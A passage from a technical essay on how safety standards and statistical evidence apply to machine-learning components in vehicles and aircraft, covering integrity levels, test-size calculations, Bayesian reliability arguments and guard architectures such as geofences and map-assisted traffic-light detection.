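Outside cars and aircraft, many industries use IEC 61508, which has safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that AI systems can be assigned a SIL like other electronic systems, because the hazard analysis treats the system as a black box. It suggests that autonomous vehicles and nursing robots need a SIL, but that assistance systems normally do not if a human can always override them. This exception needs care because the human may not be watching, as in the Uber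 crash.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) comes closer to grading reliance itself. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical national edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report gives an example scheme with two scales. The first, the "usage level", describes what the AI does in relation to a safety function. The examples in this table are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
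|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-relevant system and can make automated decisions | A detector triggers a robot's emergency stop |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-relevant system but cannot make its decisions | A model checks the brake sensors for wear |
| B1 | Helps only in development, but the function it helped to create can make automated decisions | An AI tool writes the code that decides when to brake |
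| B2 | Helps only in development, and no automated decisions can result | A model suggests extra test scenes to engineers |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned route planner changes how often a conventional emergency brake has to act |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because of strict separation | A model on an isolated computer estimates delivery times |

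The second scale is the "technology class", which depends on whether suitable methods exist for developing and reviewing the AI:

- In Class I, existing functional safety standards are sufficient. A simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer set by hand could belong here.
- In Class II, existing standards cover only part of the task, but engineers can identify extra methods for the rest. An example might be a network that recognises one standard sign in controlled lighting, if extra checks on its data and performance can show that it is good enough.
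- In Class III, nobody knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. A network that has to interpret any street scene might belong here.

One component can contain elements of several classes. The ordinary software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

At usage levels A to C, existing safety methods are enough for Class I, while Class II needs additional requirements. Class III had no adequate set of methods when ISO and IEC published the report. At level D, existing methods are enough for every class, and the model may continue to learn during operation. Developers therefore have a strong reason to argue that their AI belongs at level D.

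In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), for example, AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the result to the operators. The design places the AI at level D because a separate, conventional system performs the emergency shutdown. But the predictions are meant to change what the operators do. If a wrong prediction led them to ignore a growing leak, the shutdown system would have to act more often. TR 5469 uses a change in how often a safety system has to act as its example for level C. Level D is defensible only if the operators' behaviour cannot affect the demands on the shutdown system.

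The levels also classify a component's role without measuring how much safety depends on it. TR 5469 notes that a diagnostic function may be critical to safety or one minor contributor among many, and both could be A2. The detectors in the two shuttles would both be A1, since neither shuttle could meet the limit without its detector. The first detector would move to level C only if the radar could meet the limit by itself.

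### Rules still in preparation

ISO and IEC are developing TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469 that would turn its discussion into requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because existing general safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will include requirements for AI within safety functions, conventional functions that keep an AI system safe, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The comment period on a draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. The hydrogen paper, from October, still describes TS 22440 as a committee draft, so its contents may still change.

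For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements, so the document instead helps developers build an assurance argument for each project. It covers uses that correspond to levels A1, A2 and C in TR 5469, but does not adopt the levels or classes.

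*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component. The paper argues that the older standards do not provide this breakdown for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. The lane-keeping study showed that this step can be the hardest part of the work.

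ISO plans to replace the single document with a series of full international standards. It abandoned an earlier proposal for a Part 2 in March 2026, then registered a new *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* on 7 October, alongside a Part 1 on definitions. The new Part 2 is to contain general requirements for any type of AI, and later parts would add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. Registration is an early stage, so car makers will have to work with the 2024 document for now.

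A separate project led by Chinese and American experts would rely more on numbers. It aims to set a maximum failure rate and divide it among the AI subsystems for different driving scenarios (王, 2026, *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*). Li Bo, a researcher at a Chinese institute for vehicle standards, put the maximum at one incident per 10,000 operating hours. That is 10,000 times the rate allowed in the lane-keeping study, although an "incident" may be much less serious than leaving the safe drivable area.

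In Europe, EASA published its first proposal for AI rules on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). Reinforcement learning and generative AI are to follow. The two levels describe how people and AI share the work, so they are closer to degrees of autonomy than to degrees of reliance. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards these area-specific requirements.

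### Whether grades for careful development suit a trained model

ASILs and DALs are based on the assumption that conventional software, which does not wear out, fails because of mistakes people make when specifying, writing or checking it. More careful work should leave fewer mistakes, so the standards require more reviews, more tests and more independence between developers and testers for the highest grades.

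This reasoning fits a trained model poorly, because the model's behaviour comes more from data than from a specification, as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) notes. A team can follow every step correctly and still produce a detector that misses 2% of pedestrians, and a more careful code review would not reveal those misses.

For aviation software at level A, developers must show, among other things, that their tests exercise every decision in the code and every condition that can change its outcome. But the code that runs a neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, with few decisions, so a handful of images may be enough to exercise all of it. Replacing the trained parameters with random numbers would make the detector useless but leave the test coverage unchanged.

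The usual reply is that engineers can keep the grades and change the methods. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) keeps the principle that the rigour of development should match the ASIL. It goes through the software requirements of ISO 26262, adapts those that do not suit machine learning and adds new ones. For instance, developers would write a partial specification where nobody can write a complete one. The white paper on certified systems suggests treating training data as part of the detailed requirements, which would make the data subject to review. ISO/PAS 8800 similarly compares ISO 26262 with the needs of machine learning. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the two standards together to a model that estimates how much charge a car battery has left. The first step is to decide which parts of the system ISO 26262 still covers and which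 need the additional guidance.

Adapted grades would be useful. For an ASIL D function, they could require a second group of people to check the labels, or test data that covers a wider range of weather. However, how much such measures would improve performance is still unclear. If better labelling reduces a detector's miss rate from 3% to 2%, no table shows whether that is enough for ASIL B or ASIL D. Engineers also rely partly on experience to link rigour to failure rate in conventional software, but they have decades of experience with it.

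*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* considers numerical criteria for ML components that have a SIL or an ASIL. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes replacing fixed rules with an assurance case, in which developers argue that the measures they chose are sufficient for their system. This suits unusual systems better, but assessors lose a common checklist and have to judge each argument individually. It seems most sensible to combine the two approaches, with the SIL or ASIL setting a minimum level of care and the safety case separately stating what performance the system needs from the model.

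### Hands-off driving without an integrity level

A safety case may rely even on a component with the lowest grade, which carries no integrity level. The hands-off driving feature that Abbaspour and colleagues analysed seems to be an example. In their scenario, a car is on a road that resembles a motorway and runs close to one. The perception software wrongly places the car on the motorway and offers the feature, and the driver accepts. The system then calculates a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

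Abbaspour and colleagues rated this event S2, E2 and C2 under ISO 26262, which gives QM. With the same severity and controllability, E3 would give ASIL A and E4 would give ASIL B. As a guide, ISO 26262 associates E2 with situations that take up less than 1% of operating time or that most drivers meet a few times a year. E3 begins at 1% of operating time or about once a month, and E4 applies above 10% or on almost every drive. A commuter who uses a road beside a motorway every day would be at E4. The rating concerns typical use rather than one driver's, so the developer would need data on where its customers drive to justify E2.

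The result is just as sensitive to the other two ratings. QM may be correct, but the three class numbers add up to 6, the highest total that still gives QM, so raising any of them by one step would give ASIL A. Controllability could be worse than C2 because a driver whose hands are off the wheel may need longer to react. Severity could be worse than S2 because the analysis of causes includes a collision with oncoming traffic, which could easily be fatal.

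The QM rating also depends on the driver's responsibility, but Abbaspour and colleagues note that drivers may not know which conditions the feature needs. A driver who sees the offer on the display will reasonably take it as a sign that the road is suitable. The safety case therefore relies on the perception software, which has no integrity level. If that software were unreliable, the claim "drivers take their hands off the wheel only on suitable roads" would lose most of its support. The broader claim that the car will not crash would keep some support, because the driver should still be watching the road.

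The requirements in the example give a rough idea of how the burden is shared. The perception software may make no more than one false classification in ten hours of operation, or one in 1,000 kilometres at 100 km/h. Abbaspour and colleagues use an illustrative target for the whole feature of one undesired event, such as a collision, in a million kilometres. If the software made errors at the permitted rate, no more than one error in 1,000 could be allowed to lead to such an event. The driver and the other protections would have to keep the rest from doing so, and the safety case would need evidence that they can.

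The group drafting TS 22440 has discussed the same problem for uses below SIL 1. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025) reports that some people want only light regulation of such uses. Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, thinks developers should still have to manage their requirements and versions and provide solid proof that the concept works, and says the group was moving in that direction. The developer of the hands-off feature would then have to show how well the software recognises suitable roads, even if the exposure rating stayed at E2.

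## How strong a claim about an ML component the evidence can support

A safety case can rely on an ML component only as far as the evidence allows. In the previous section's example, the evidence must support a miss rate of at most one in 100 for the shuttle with radar braking and one in 10,000 for the shuttle without it. If the engineers cannot support the one-in-10,000 claim, they have to change the design or the conditions of use, no matter how good they believe the detector is.

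### What tests measure and what a safety case needs

Tests of object detectors usually measure precision, recall or mean average precision. But a safety case needs the probability that the component fails when the system needs it (the probability of failure on demand) or the number of dangerous failures per hour, and either figure has to hold in the real environment.

In their templates for Dstl, Bloomfield and colleagues cite a test in which YOLOv3, a widely used detector, had a recall of 0.87 for traffic lights. This supports a claim that the detector finds 87% of traffic lights like those in the test images, but not a claim about how often a car will run a red light. In a related test, most errors were missed lights rather than confusions of red and green, and most happened far from the light. A car programmed to expect lights at known locations, and to treat any it fails to detect as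 red, could cope with such errors. A detector with the same recall that sometimes mistook red for green at close range would be far more dangerous.

Misses also tend to persist, as they did in the sign-detection example. One tracking program in the same report had a recall of 76% across individual video frames, but it lost 22% of the people for most of the time it was supposed to follow them. If the misses had been independent, it would have lost hardly anyone for that long.

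*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2019) distinguishes errors from failures. An error is any difference between the component's output and the correct one. It becomes a failure when, for example, it exceeds a specified bound. Engineers have to choose that bound from the hazard analysis before they can count failures.

### Testing without a failure

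If a component fails with probability *p* on each independent demand, its chance of completing *n* demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, engineers choose *n* so that this chance is at most 5%:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The first shuttle's detector would have to handle about 300 obstacles without a miss, and the second shuttle's about 30,000. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same formula gives three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles running day and night would need 34 years to accumulate those hours, with no software changes that might affect the result.

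The 95% confidence level means that a component with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or worse would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a component that passes has a 95% chance of having a failure probability below 10⁻⁴, because that also depends on what the engineers knew before the test.

Even a detector that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 demands without a failure. Engineers can plan for a few failures instead, but then they need more tests. Measuring a failure rate of 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ to within ±0.5 × 10⁻⁴ takes about 77,000 randomly chosen cases, according to a formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026). People have to label each case, and the paper recommends generating simulated tests because labelling so much data usually takes a very long time.

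The other difficulty is that the formula, as with Pai's 26,393 samples, counts independent encounters rather than video frames. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, treat each decision by a component as one demand, but accept that successive decisions may be linked and that independence is at best an approximation. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, add a separate probability that one failure follows another, so an assessor can examine how much the independence assumption matters.

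### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Engineers usually have some evidence before testing, such as design reviews, simulation results or experience with similar products. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete "prior", a distribution that gives the probability of every possible failure rate before testing. Few assessors could justify one, and when tests produce almost no failures, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the result.

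Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) set out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. After *n* demands without a failure, the confidence that the true failure probability is within a limit *p*, which is less strict than the goal, is at least:

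θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The worst prior puts all the doubt just above *p*, where an unacceptable component is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. Suppose the limit is 10⁻³ per demand and the engineers aimed for 10⁻⁴.

| Confidence before testing that the component meets the goal | Failure-free demands needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
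| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| Classical test, with no prior | 2,995 |

Strong earlier evidence cuts the required testing by almost three-quarters, but 50% prior confidence doesn't reduce it. The pattern is the same for rarer events. Human drivers cause about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, under the classical test, a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show that its rate is no higher. With 90% prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than humans, 69 million miles would be enough, but with 10% confidence it would need 476 million.

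For an ML component, the prior confidence is the assumption most likely to fail. Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% might be justified if simple, conventional safety functions back up the ML, because engineers can verify those functions thoroughly. A developer who has only a trained model and its test scores has no such basis. If only 50% were justified, the 830 failure-free demands in the example would give just 68% confidence. Testing by this method can also never support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no prior belief about any stricter level.

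The method also assumes that the component and its surroundings stay the same. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality and wants to move to another. If the assessor is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs about 19 million more miles there. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than it needed in the first city, because the assessor's 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied only to the first city and a weak comparison between the cities is a poor replacement for it. The same calculation applies to a retrained model, with the old and new versions in place of the two cities.

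A single failure can be even more damaging. Salako and Muhammad analyse a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the log records only that the monitor failed once, the assessor can calculate how many further successes will restore the lost confidence. But if the log identifies the failure as a missed intervention, the assessor may have no evidence against the possibility that an acceptable monitor would almost never make this type of error. The worst-case confidence then falls to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it without separate evidence of how often even a good monitor makes each type of error. Omitting the type of failure therefore makes a record look stronger than it is, even in a calculation meant to be cautious.

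### Vehicle records from 2021 and component data now

In 2021 Bloomfield and colleagues gave examples of claims that the available evidence might support. One claim, based on 110 disengagements (when control passed to the human driver) over 1.4 million miles, was that the vehicle would average at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. Conventional cars in the United States had about two crashes per million miles.

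Counting every disengagement as a crash gives roughly the figure of 89. This is pessimistic, because simulations by Google's self-driving project suggested that only about one in five manual disengagements would have led to a collision. But a fifth of 89 is still about nine times the figure for ordinary cars. Bloomfield and colleagues called their examples speculative, and the claim is mainly useful for showing how little such a record could support at the time.

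Driverless fleets have covered far more miles since then, but a vehicle's longer record is not automatically evidence about its ML component. If radar braking stops the car after the detector misses a pedestrian, the crash record does not show the miss. Bloomfield and colleagues make the same point about disengagement records, which omit sensor failures that other parts of the system corrected.

Developers can now collect evidence on the component itself by running it in "shadow mode", in which the vehicle records the component's outputs without acting on them. They then need to establish what the correct output would have been. This is fairly easy if nothing interfered with later events. But if a monitor made the car brake, the absence of a crash does not show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how to use a simulation to reconstruct what would have happened without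 the braking, but their statistical method does not account for errors in the simulation.

### Dividing the inputs into small regions

An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use it to estimate the probability λ that a classifier gets its next input wrong. They divide the possible inputs into *m* small cells and calculate:

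λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ, summed over *i* = 1 to *m*

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that cell. In an invented example with only three large cells, suppose that 95% of signs are clean, 4% are dirty and 1% have snow on them, and that the model misclassifies 1%, 10% and 50% of them respectively. The overall probability of misclassification, the sum of Opᵢλᵢ over the cells, is then 1.85%, and the 1% of signs with snow on them account for more than a quarter of it.

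The real cells are much smaller. The method has four steps:

1. Find the smallest distance between two examples with different labels, and make the cells smaller than that, so that each should have only one correct answer.
2. Estimate from collected data how often inputs fall in each cell.
3. Feed the model random variations from inside the cell and count the wrong answers.
4. Add up the weighted results and calculate their combined uncertainty.

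Dong and colleagues first tried this on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The model got 1.8% of ordinary test points wrong, but the estimated failure probability was only 0.49%. The published 97.5% upper bound is barely higher, at 0.4899%. This bound is doubtful, because the paper's formula and reported variance give about 0.88%. The formula gives the published bound only if the figures listed as variances are really standard deviations.

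Images have too many possible cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues use another neural network to compress each image into a few numbers, from which they estimate how common that kind of image is. They then test random variations of a sample of the original images. They compare normal training with adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered to mislead it.

| Images and training | Error on ordinary test images | Estimated failure probability per input |
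|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, normal | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial | 2.1% | 0.02% |
| Small colour photographs, normal | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Small colour photographs, adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

The two measures rank the models in opposite orders for the photographs. An engineer who looked only at test error would choose the normally trained model, although small disturbances cause it to make errors much more often. Whether that choice would be a mistake depends on how closely the random disturbances resemble those a real camera produces. The method assumes that all variations within a cell are equally likely, and Dong and colleagues accept that this assumption needs justification in each safety case.

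The method was also applied to three more realistic systems. For a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six kinds of object, adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability, but mean average precision fell from 0.92 to 0.85. For a small ground robot that reads five kinds of road sign, precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and the results suggested that a loss this large could make the component less reliable overall. For a hospital tool that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients, the method's estimate matched one from 100,000 random samples.

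The method is weakest in cells without labelled data, where it takes the model's most frequent answer as correct. A model that is consistently wrong in such a cell therefore appears reliable. In the version for images, cells far from any collected image have no chance of being sampled. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the model may perform very badly in some regions and suggest paying people to label more examples. Their estimates also cover only classification, so a safety case would need further evidence that the component locates objects correctly, detects them in time and tracks them.

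### Performance in different situations

Larger regions are easier to interpret. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the operational design domain into situations such as "rain at night" and keep a separate performance estimate for each. They tested a recent detector, YOLOv12, on 10,000 road images and counted how many of the people in them it found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
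|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall figure has a very small statistical uncertainty because it comes from 24,650 people, but only 22 of them were in fog at dawn or dusk, so it provides almost no evidence about recall in those conditions. The estimate for those conditions is 25% rather than 5 out of 22 because the calculation starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With so few observations, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. Herd and colleagues conclude that the developer should collect more data on such conditions or restrict use in them. The detector already appears to be worse there, since even 44% is well below the overall 65%. However, if several of the 22 people were in the same image,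 the evidence is weaker than 22 independent observations would provide.

The detector's average recall also depends on how common each situation is where the vehicle operates. About one in 1,100 people in these images appears in fog at dawn or dusk. In a harbour town where one in five did, the same detector's average recall would be about 57%.

CUBICS can combine the situations into one estimate, weighted by how often each occurs. For detecting people, this left estimated recall at 65% but gave an uncertainty score about 21 times higher than pooling the counts did. The combined score includes uncertainty from scarce data on rare situations and from not knowing exactly how common each situation is. Estimates based on little data are also sensitive to mistakes in the records. When Herd and colleagues moved some clear-day results into the fog category, the estimated recall in fog rose noticeably.

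Defining situations in more detail leaves less data for each one. Ten yes-or-no conditions create 1,024 situations, many of which would have few observations or none. With coarser situations, an average can hide how the component performs on a group such as pedestrians in dark clothing at night. Herd and colleagues also count every missed person equally, although missing someone directly in front of the car is much worse than missing someone in the distance. Old results keep their full weight even if the component's performance has changed.

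### Relating component errors to the system

These methods estimate how often the component is wrong, but they don't close the metric gap between component and system. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) tries to close it with "assurance measures". An assurance property is a statement such as "the aircraft stays within two metres of the runway centreline while taxiing". Its assurance measure is the probability that the statement is true, given the evidence.

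In one example, a neural network uses camera images to estimate an uncrewed aircraft's distance from the centreline, and a conventional controller steers. A probabilistic model describes how the aircraft's true position depends on its previous position, the network's estimates and the current image. The model can therefore represent an error that persists and gradually takes the aircraft off course. It also includes a check for unfamiliar images, because they are a poor guide to the aircraft's position.

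The result is in the terms that a safety case needs, but the researchers fitted their model to simulated data from the same set of environments as the network's training and test data. If those environments lack an important condition, such as a wet runway at night, both the network and the model used to evaluate it may be wrong under that condition.

### Two kinds of doubt

An assessor can doubt a measured failure rate because the sample may be too small, which would make the result partly luck, or because the test data may not represent real use. Pai proves that a classifier's expected error rate equals its failure probability, but engineers can estimate that rate only from representative test data.

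Suppose a detector misses 1% of signs in a test. With 10,000 independent images, the margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points, and with a million it is 0.02. Now suppose the test images contain no snow, but 5% of real signs have snow on them and the detector misses 40% of those. The true miss rate is then about 3%. Testing on more images without snow would only narrow the margin of error around 1% and make the engineers more confident in a figure that is too low.

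Conditions missing from the tests limit what the engineers can claim, however many tests they run. If 0.1% of real demands arise in such conditions, the component might fail on all of them, so without other evidence about those conditions the engineers cannot claim a failure probability below 0.1%. To support the second shuttle's limit of one in 10,000, they would have to show that untested conditions account for less than one demand in 10,000, and for a limit of 10⁻⁹, less than one in a billion.

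Regulators have begun to ask for evidence that data are representative. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) proposes a check that corresponds to an EASA objective for representative data. It first tests whether every part of the operating domain has enough data, then compares the distribution of the data with the distribution expected in use. In a case study of two neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, no single measure was sufficient. The chi-squared test was unusable on such large datasets, so the paper uses measures of the size of a difference, which depend less on sample size.

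A good result on this check means the data match the expected distribution, but in the case study that distribution was assumed. The paper suggests replacing the assumed distribution with data from real operation. Even then, the comparison covers only the characteristics that engineers chose to record.

A detector's performance can depend on location as much as on weather. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a traffic-light detector with an average precision of 0.85 on German images, 0.55 on Brazilian and 0.51 on American, although it was trained on data from all three countries. To use such a detector in a fourth country, a developer needs data from that country, and a larger German test set would not help. Until those data exist, the developer can exclude the country from the operational design domain or make the safety claim depend less on the detector.

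## Guards and diverse sensors that reduce reliance

Developers who cannot support a strict claim about an ML component can sometimes change the rest of the system so that the safety case needs only a weaker one. The shuttle with radar braking was an example. The calculation behind it is:

probability of harm = *p* × *g*

Here *p* is the probability that the ML component makes a dangerous error, and *g* is the share of those errors that the rest of the system fails to correct in time. The shuttle's limit for *p* × *g* is one in 10,000. If the radar reduces *g* to one in 100, *p* can be as high as one in 100. But if *g* is really one in five, perhaps because the camera and the radar tend to miss the same obstacles in heavy rain, *p* must be no more than one in 2,000.

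The safety case therefore replaces part of its claim about the detector with a claim about *g*, which needs its own evidence. Tests of the radar on ordinary obstacles would not provide it, because *g* depends only on the obstacles that the detector misses, and these may be difficult for the radar too.

### The guard architecture

A guard is a component, usually conventional, that monitors the ML component or its surroundings and triggers a safe recovery action at a set limit. On a drone, a neural network might plan the flight while a guard compares the drone's position with a virtual fence. If the drone comes too close to the fence, the guard hands control to a conventional autopilot, which turns the drone back.

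In their templates for Dstl, Bloomfield and colleagues make separate claims that the component performs well enough, that the guard detects in time that the system is leaving its permitted region, and that the recovery action brings the system back or makes it safe. The templates also require a side claim explaining why the three together are sufficient and why no single cause would disable both the component and the guard. Bloomfield and colleagues consider this reasoning more important than the structure of the diagram, which is unremarkable.

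Recovery actions range from a brief course correction to reduced speed, a temporary halt or the end of the mission. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) also recommends an "eyes closed" plan for the loss of every sensor, which for a road vehicle could be to slow down and stop. However, stopping is not always safe. A delivery robot that halts in the middle of a crossing creates one of the hazards its designers were trying to prevent.

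Guards are attractive partly because developers often retrain ML components. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), the safety case should attach to the guard, so that developers can replace the learned component without repeating the safety argument. The paper warns that this works only under certain conditions, which a widely used certification pattern violates. The separation could fail, for instance, if the safety case relies on a measurement that the guard catches 99% of a detector's errors. That figure applies to the version tested, and a retrained detector may make errors that the guard catches less often. The drone's fence does not have this problem, because the guard turns the drone back whatever the reason for its approach.

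### Environment, health and behaviour guards

An *environment guard* checks whether conditions suit the ML component. For example, a light sensor can stop a drone from flying by camera in the dark. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) lists measurable conditions for a self-parking car, with light in lux, rain in centimetres per hour, fog as visibility in metres and speed in kilometres per hour. Engineers can build and test a guard for such limits with their usual methods.

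Inputs that differ subtly from the training data are harder to recognise. Bloomfield and colleagues describe one method in which the network outputs a confidence value *c* between 0 and 1 along with its prediction *P*. During training, the program scores the mixture *cP* + (1 − *c*)*T*, where *T* is the correct answer, and adds a penalty for low confidence. The network therefore scores best if *c* is low when *P* is likely to be wrong and high otherwise. But *c* is not a probability, so engineers have to find a suitable threshold by testing, and repeat this whenever they retrain the model.

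A *health guard* checks the ML component itself for signs of trouble. It might repeatedly make small changes to the parts of an image that affect the answer most, and count how often the answer stays the same. If only 60 of 100 altered images of a traffic light still produced "green", the guard could make the robot wait. This method works with any kind of model, but it can fail on unfamiliar objects, because the model may give the same wrong answer every time.

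A *behaviour guard* compares inputs and outputs with limits on what is allowed or plausible. It could block a command to drive too fast for the weather, or reject a measurement in which a pedestrian moves 20 metres in a tenth of a second. These limits are easiest to set for the behaviour of the whole vehicle. A model's direct output can change abruptly even when it is correct, so it may have no clear limit.

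*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that a monitor should not treat confidence values as guarantees of safety. The monitor's purpose is to stop the system from relying on a learned component when there is no longer enough evidence that the component is competent. Herd and colleagues point out that most monitors produce only a yes-or-no signal. A log of interventions therefore doesn't reveal *g*, because it omits the errors that the guard missed.

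### When a guard is feasible

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a test for whether a guard can work. There must be a region of operation that is safe, still useful, and easier to assure than the ML component. The guard must also detect when the system is leaving this region, and do so early enough for the recovery action to work.

A drone inside a fence passes this test. Suppose it flies at 15 metres per second, takes half a second to respond and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 30 metres to stop. If its measured position may be wrong by up to 5 metres, the guard must act 35 metres inside the fence. On a square field with sides of 500 metres, this leaves 74% of the area for normal flight. The guard needs only the drone's position and speed, so engineers can check it without knowing how the neural network plans the flight.

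On a field with sides of 100 metres, the same guard would leave only 9% of the area, which is safe but too small to be of much use. Reducing the speed to 5 metres per second would shorten the margin to 10 metres and leave 64%. These figures are invented and leave out wind, but they show that a guard can be feasible at one speed and not at another.

A guard may not reduce reliance on a pedestrian detector. To check whether the detector had missed a pedestrian, the guard would have to recognise pedestrians itself, and nobody can write a complete rule for that. Dario and colleagues note that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks, so the guard would be no easier to assure than the detector.

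Engineers can avoid this difficulty by giving the guard a simpler task. Radar or laser ranging can detect a solid object in the vehicle's path without identifying it. For a delivery robot at walking pace, stopping for every such object may be enough. A car at 50 km/h needs about 21 metres to stop, assuming it takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If someone steps off the kerb 10 metres ahead, the guard will detect them too late for the car to stop. The car should have slowed down while the person was still on the pavement, which requires recognising a pedestrian who may be about to cross. The guard can therefore support the claim that the car brakes for objects in its path, but any claim that it anticipates people stepping into its path still relies on ML.

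### A traffic-light detector with a map

Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues (2019), in *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars*, combined a detector with a map of the traffic lights along an avenue in Vitória, Brazil. Their detector, YOLOv3, is now several generations old, so its performance figures are historical. The system works in four steps:

1. The car works out its own position.
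2. When it comes within 100 metres of a mapped light, the software calculates where that light should appear in the camera image and allows a margin equivalent to 1.5 metres around it.
3. It discards all detections outside the margin and takes the colour from the detection closest to a mapped light.
4. If no detection is left, the output is "off", and the car slows down and stops if necessary.

By itself, the detector found 62% of the traffic lights in images from Vitória, and 61% of its detections were correct. Possatti and colleagues then tested the whole system on recordings of five drives. Their combined results include 4,105 frames in which a relevant light was red.

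| Output when the light was red | Frames | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3,937 (96%) | Stops |
| Off | 144 | Stops |
| Green | 13 | Continues |
| No traffic light in range | 11 | Continues |

The improvement from 62% to 96% compares results on two different tasks. The detector had to find every light in the image and draw an accurate box around it, while the whole system only had to get the colour of the relevant lights right. The more useful result is that the car would have stopped in 144 of the 168 frames in which the system did not output "red". Possatti and colleagues describe the red-to-green errors as brief and far from the light.

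All five drives were on the same avenue, so the thousands of frames include few independent encounters with a traffic light. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that these results might support, for example, 60% confidence that the system correctly identifies 95% of the traffic lights in Vitória.

The map makes a missed light less dangerous, but the safety case now needs several new claims:

- **The map is complete and up to date.** A temporary light at roadworks would not be on it, and the software would discard a correct detection of that light. The car could then drive through on red, a hazard that the map itself has created.
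- **The map assigns each light to the right lane.** The avenue has separate lights for cars turning left and going straight on, and the camera usually sees both sets.
- **The car knows where it is.** Satellite positioning was not accurate enough, so the car also compared laser measurements with a stored map of its surroundings. Earlier experiments had put its error at no more than 0.28 metres along the road and 0.14 metres across it. With a much larger error, the software might choose the green light for another lane.
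- **The car drives itself only on mapped routes.**

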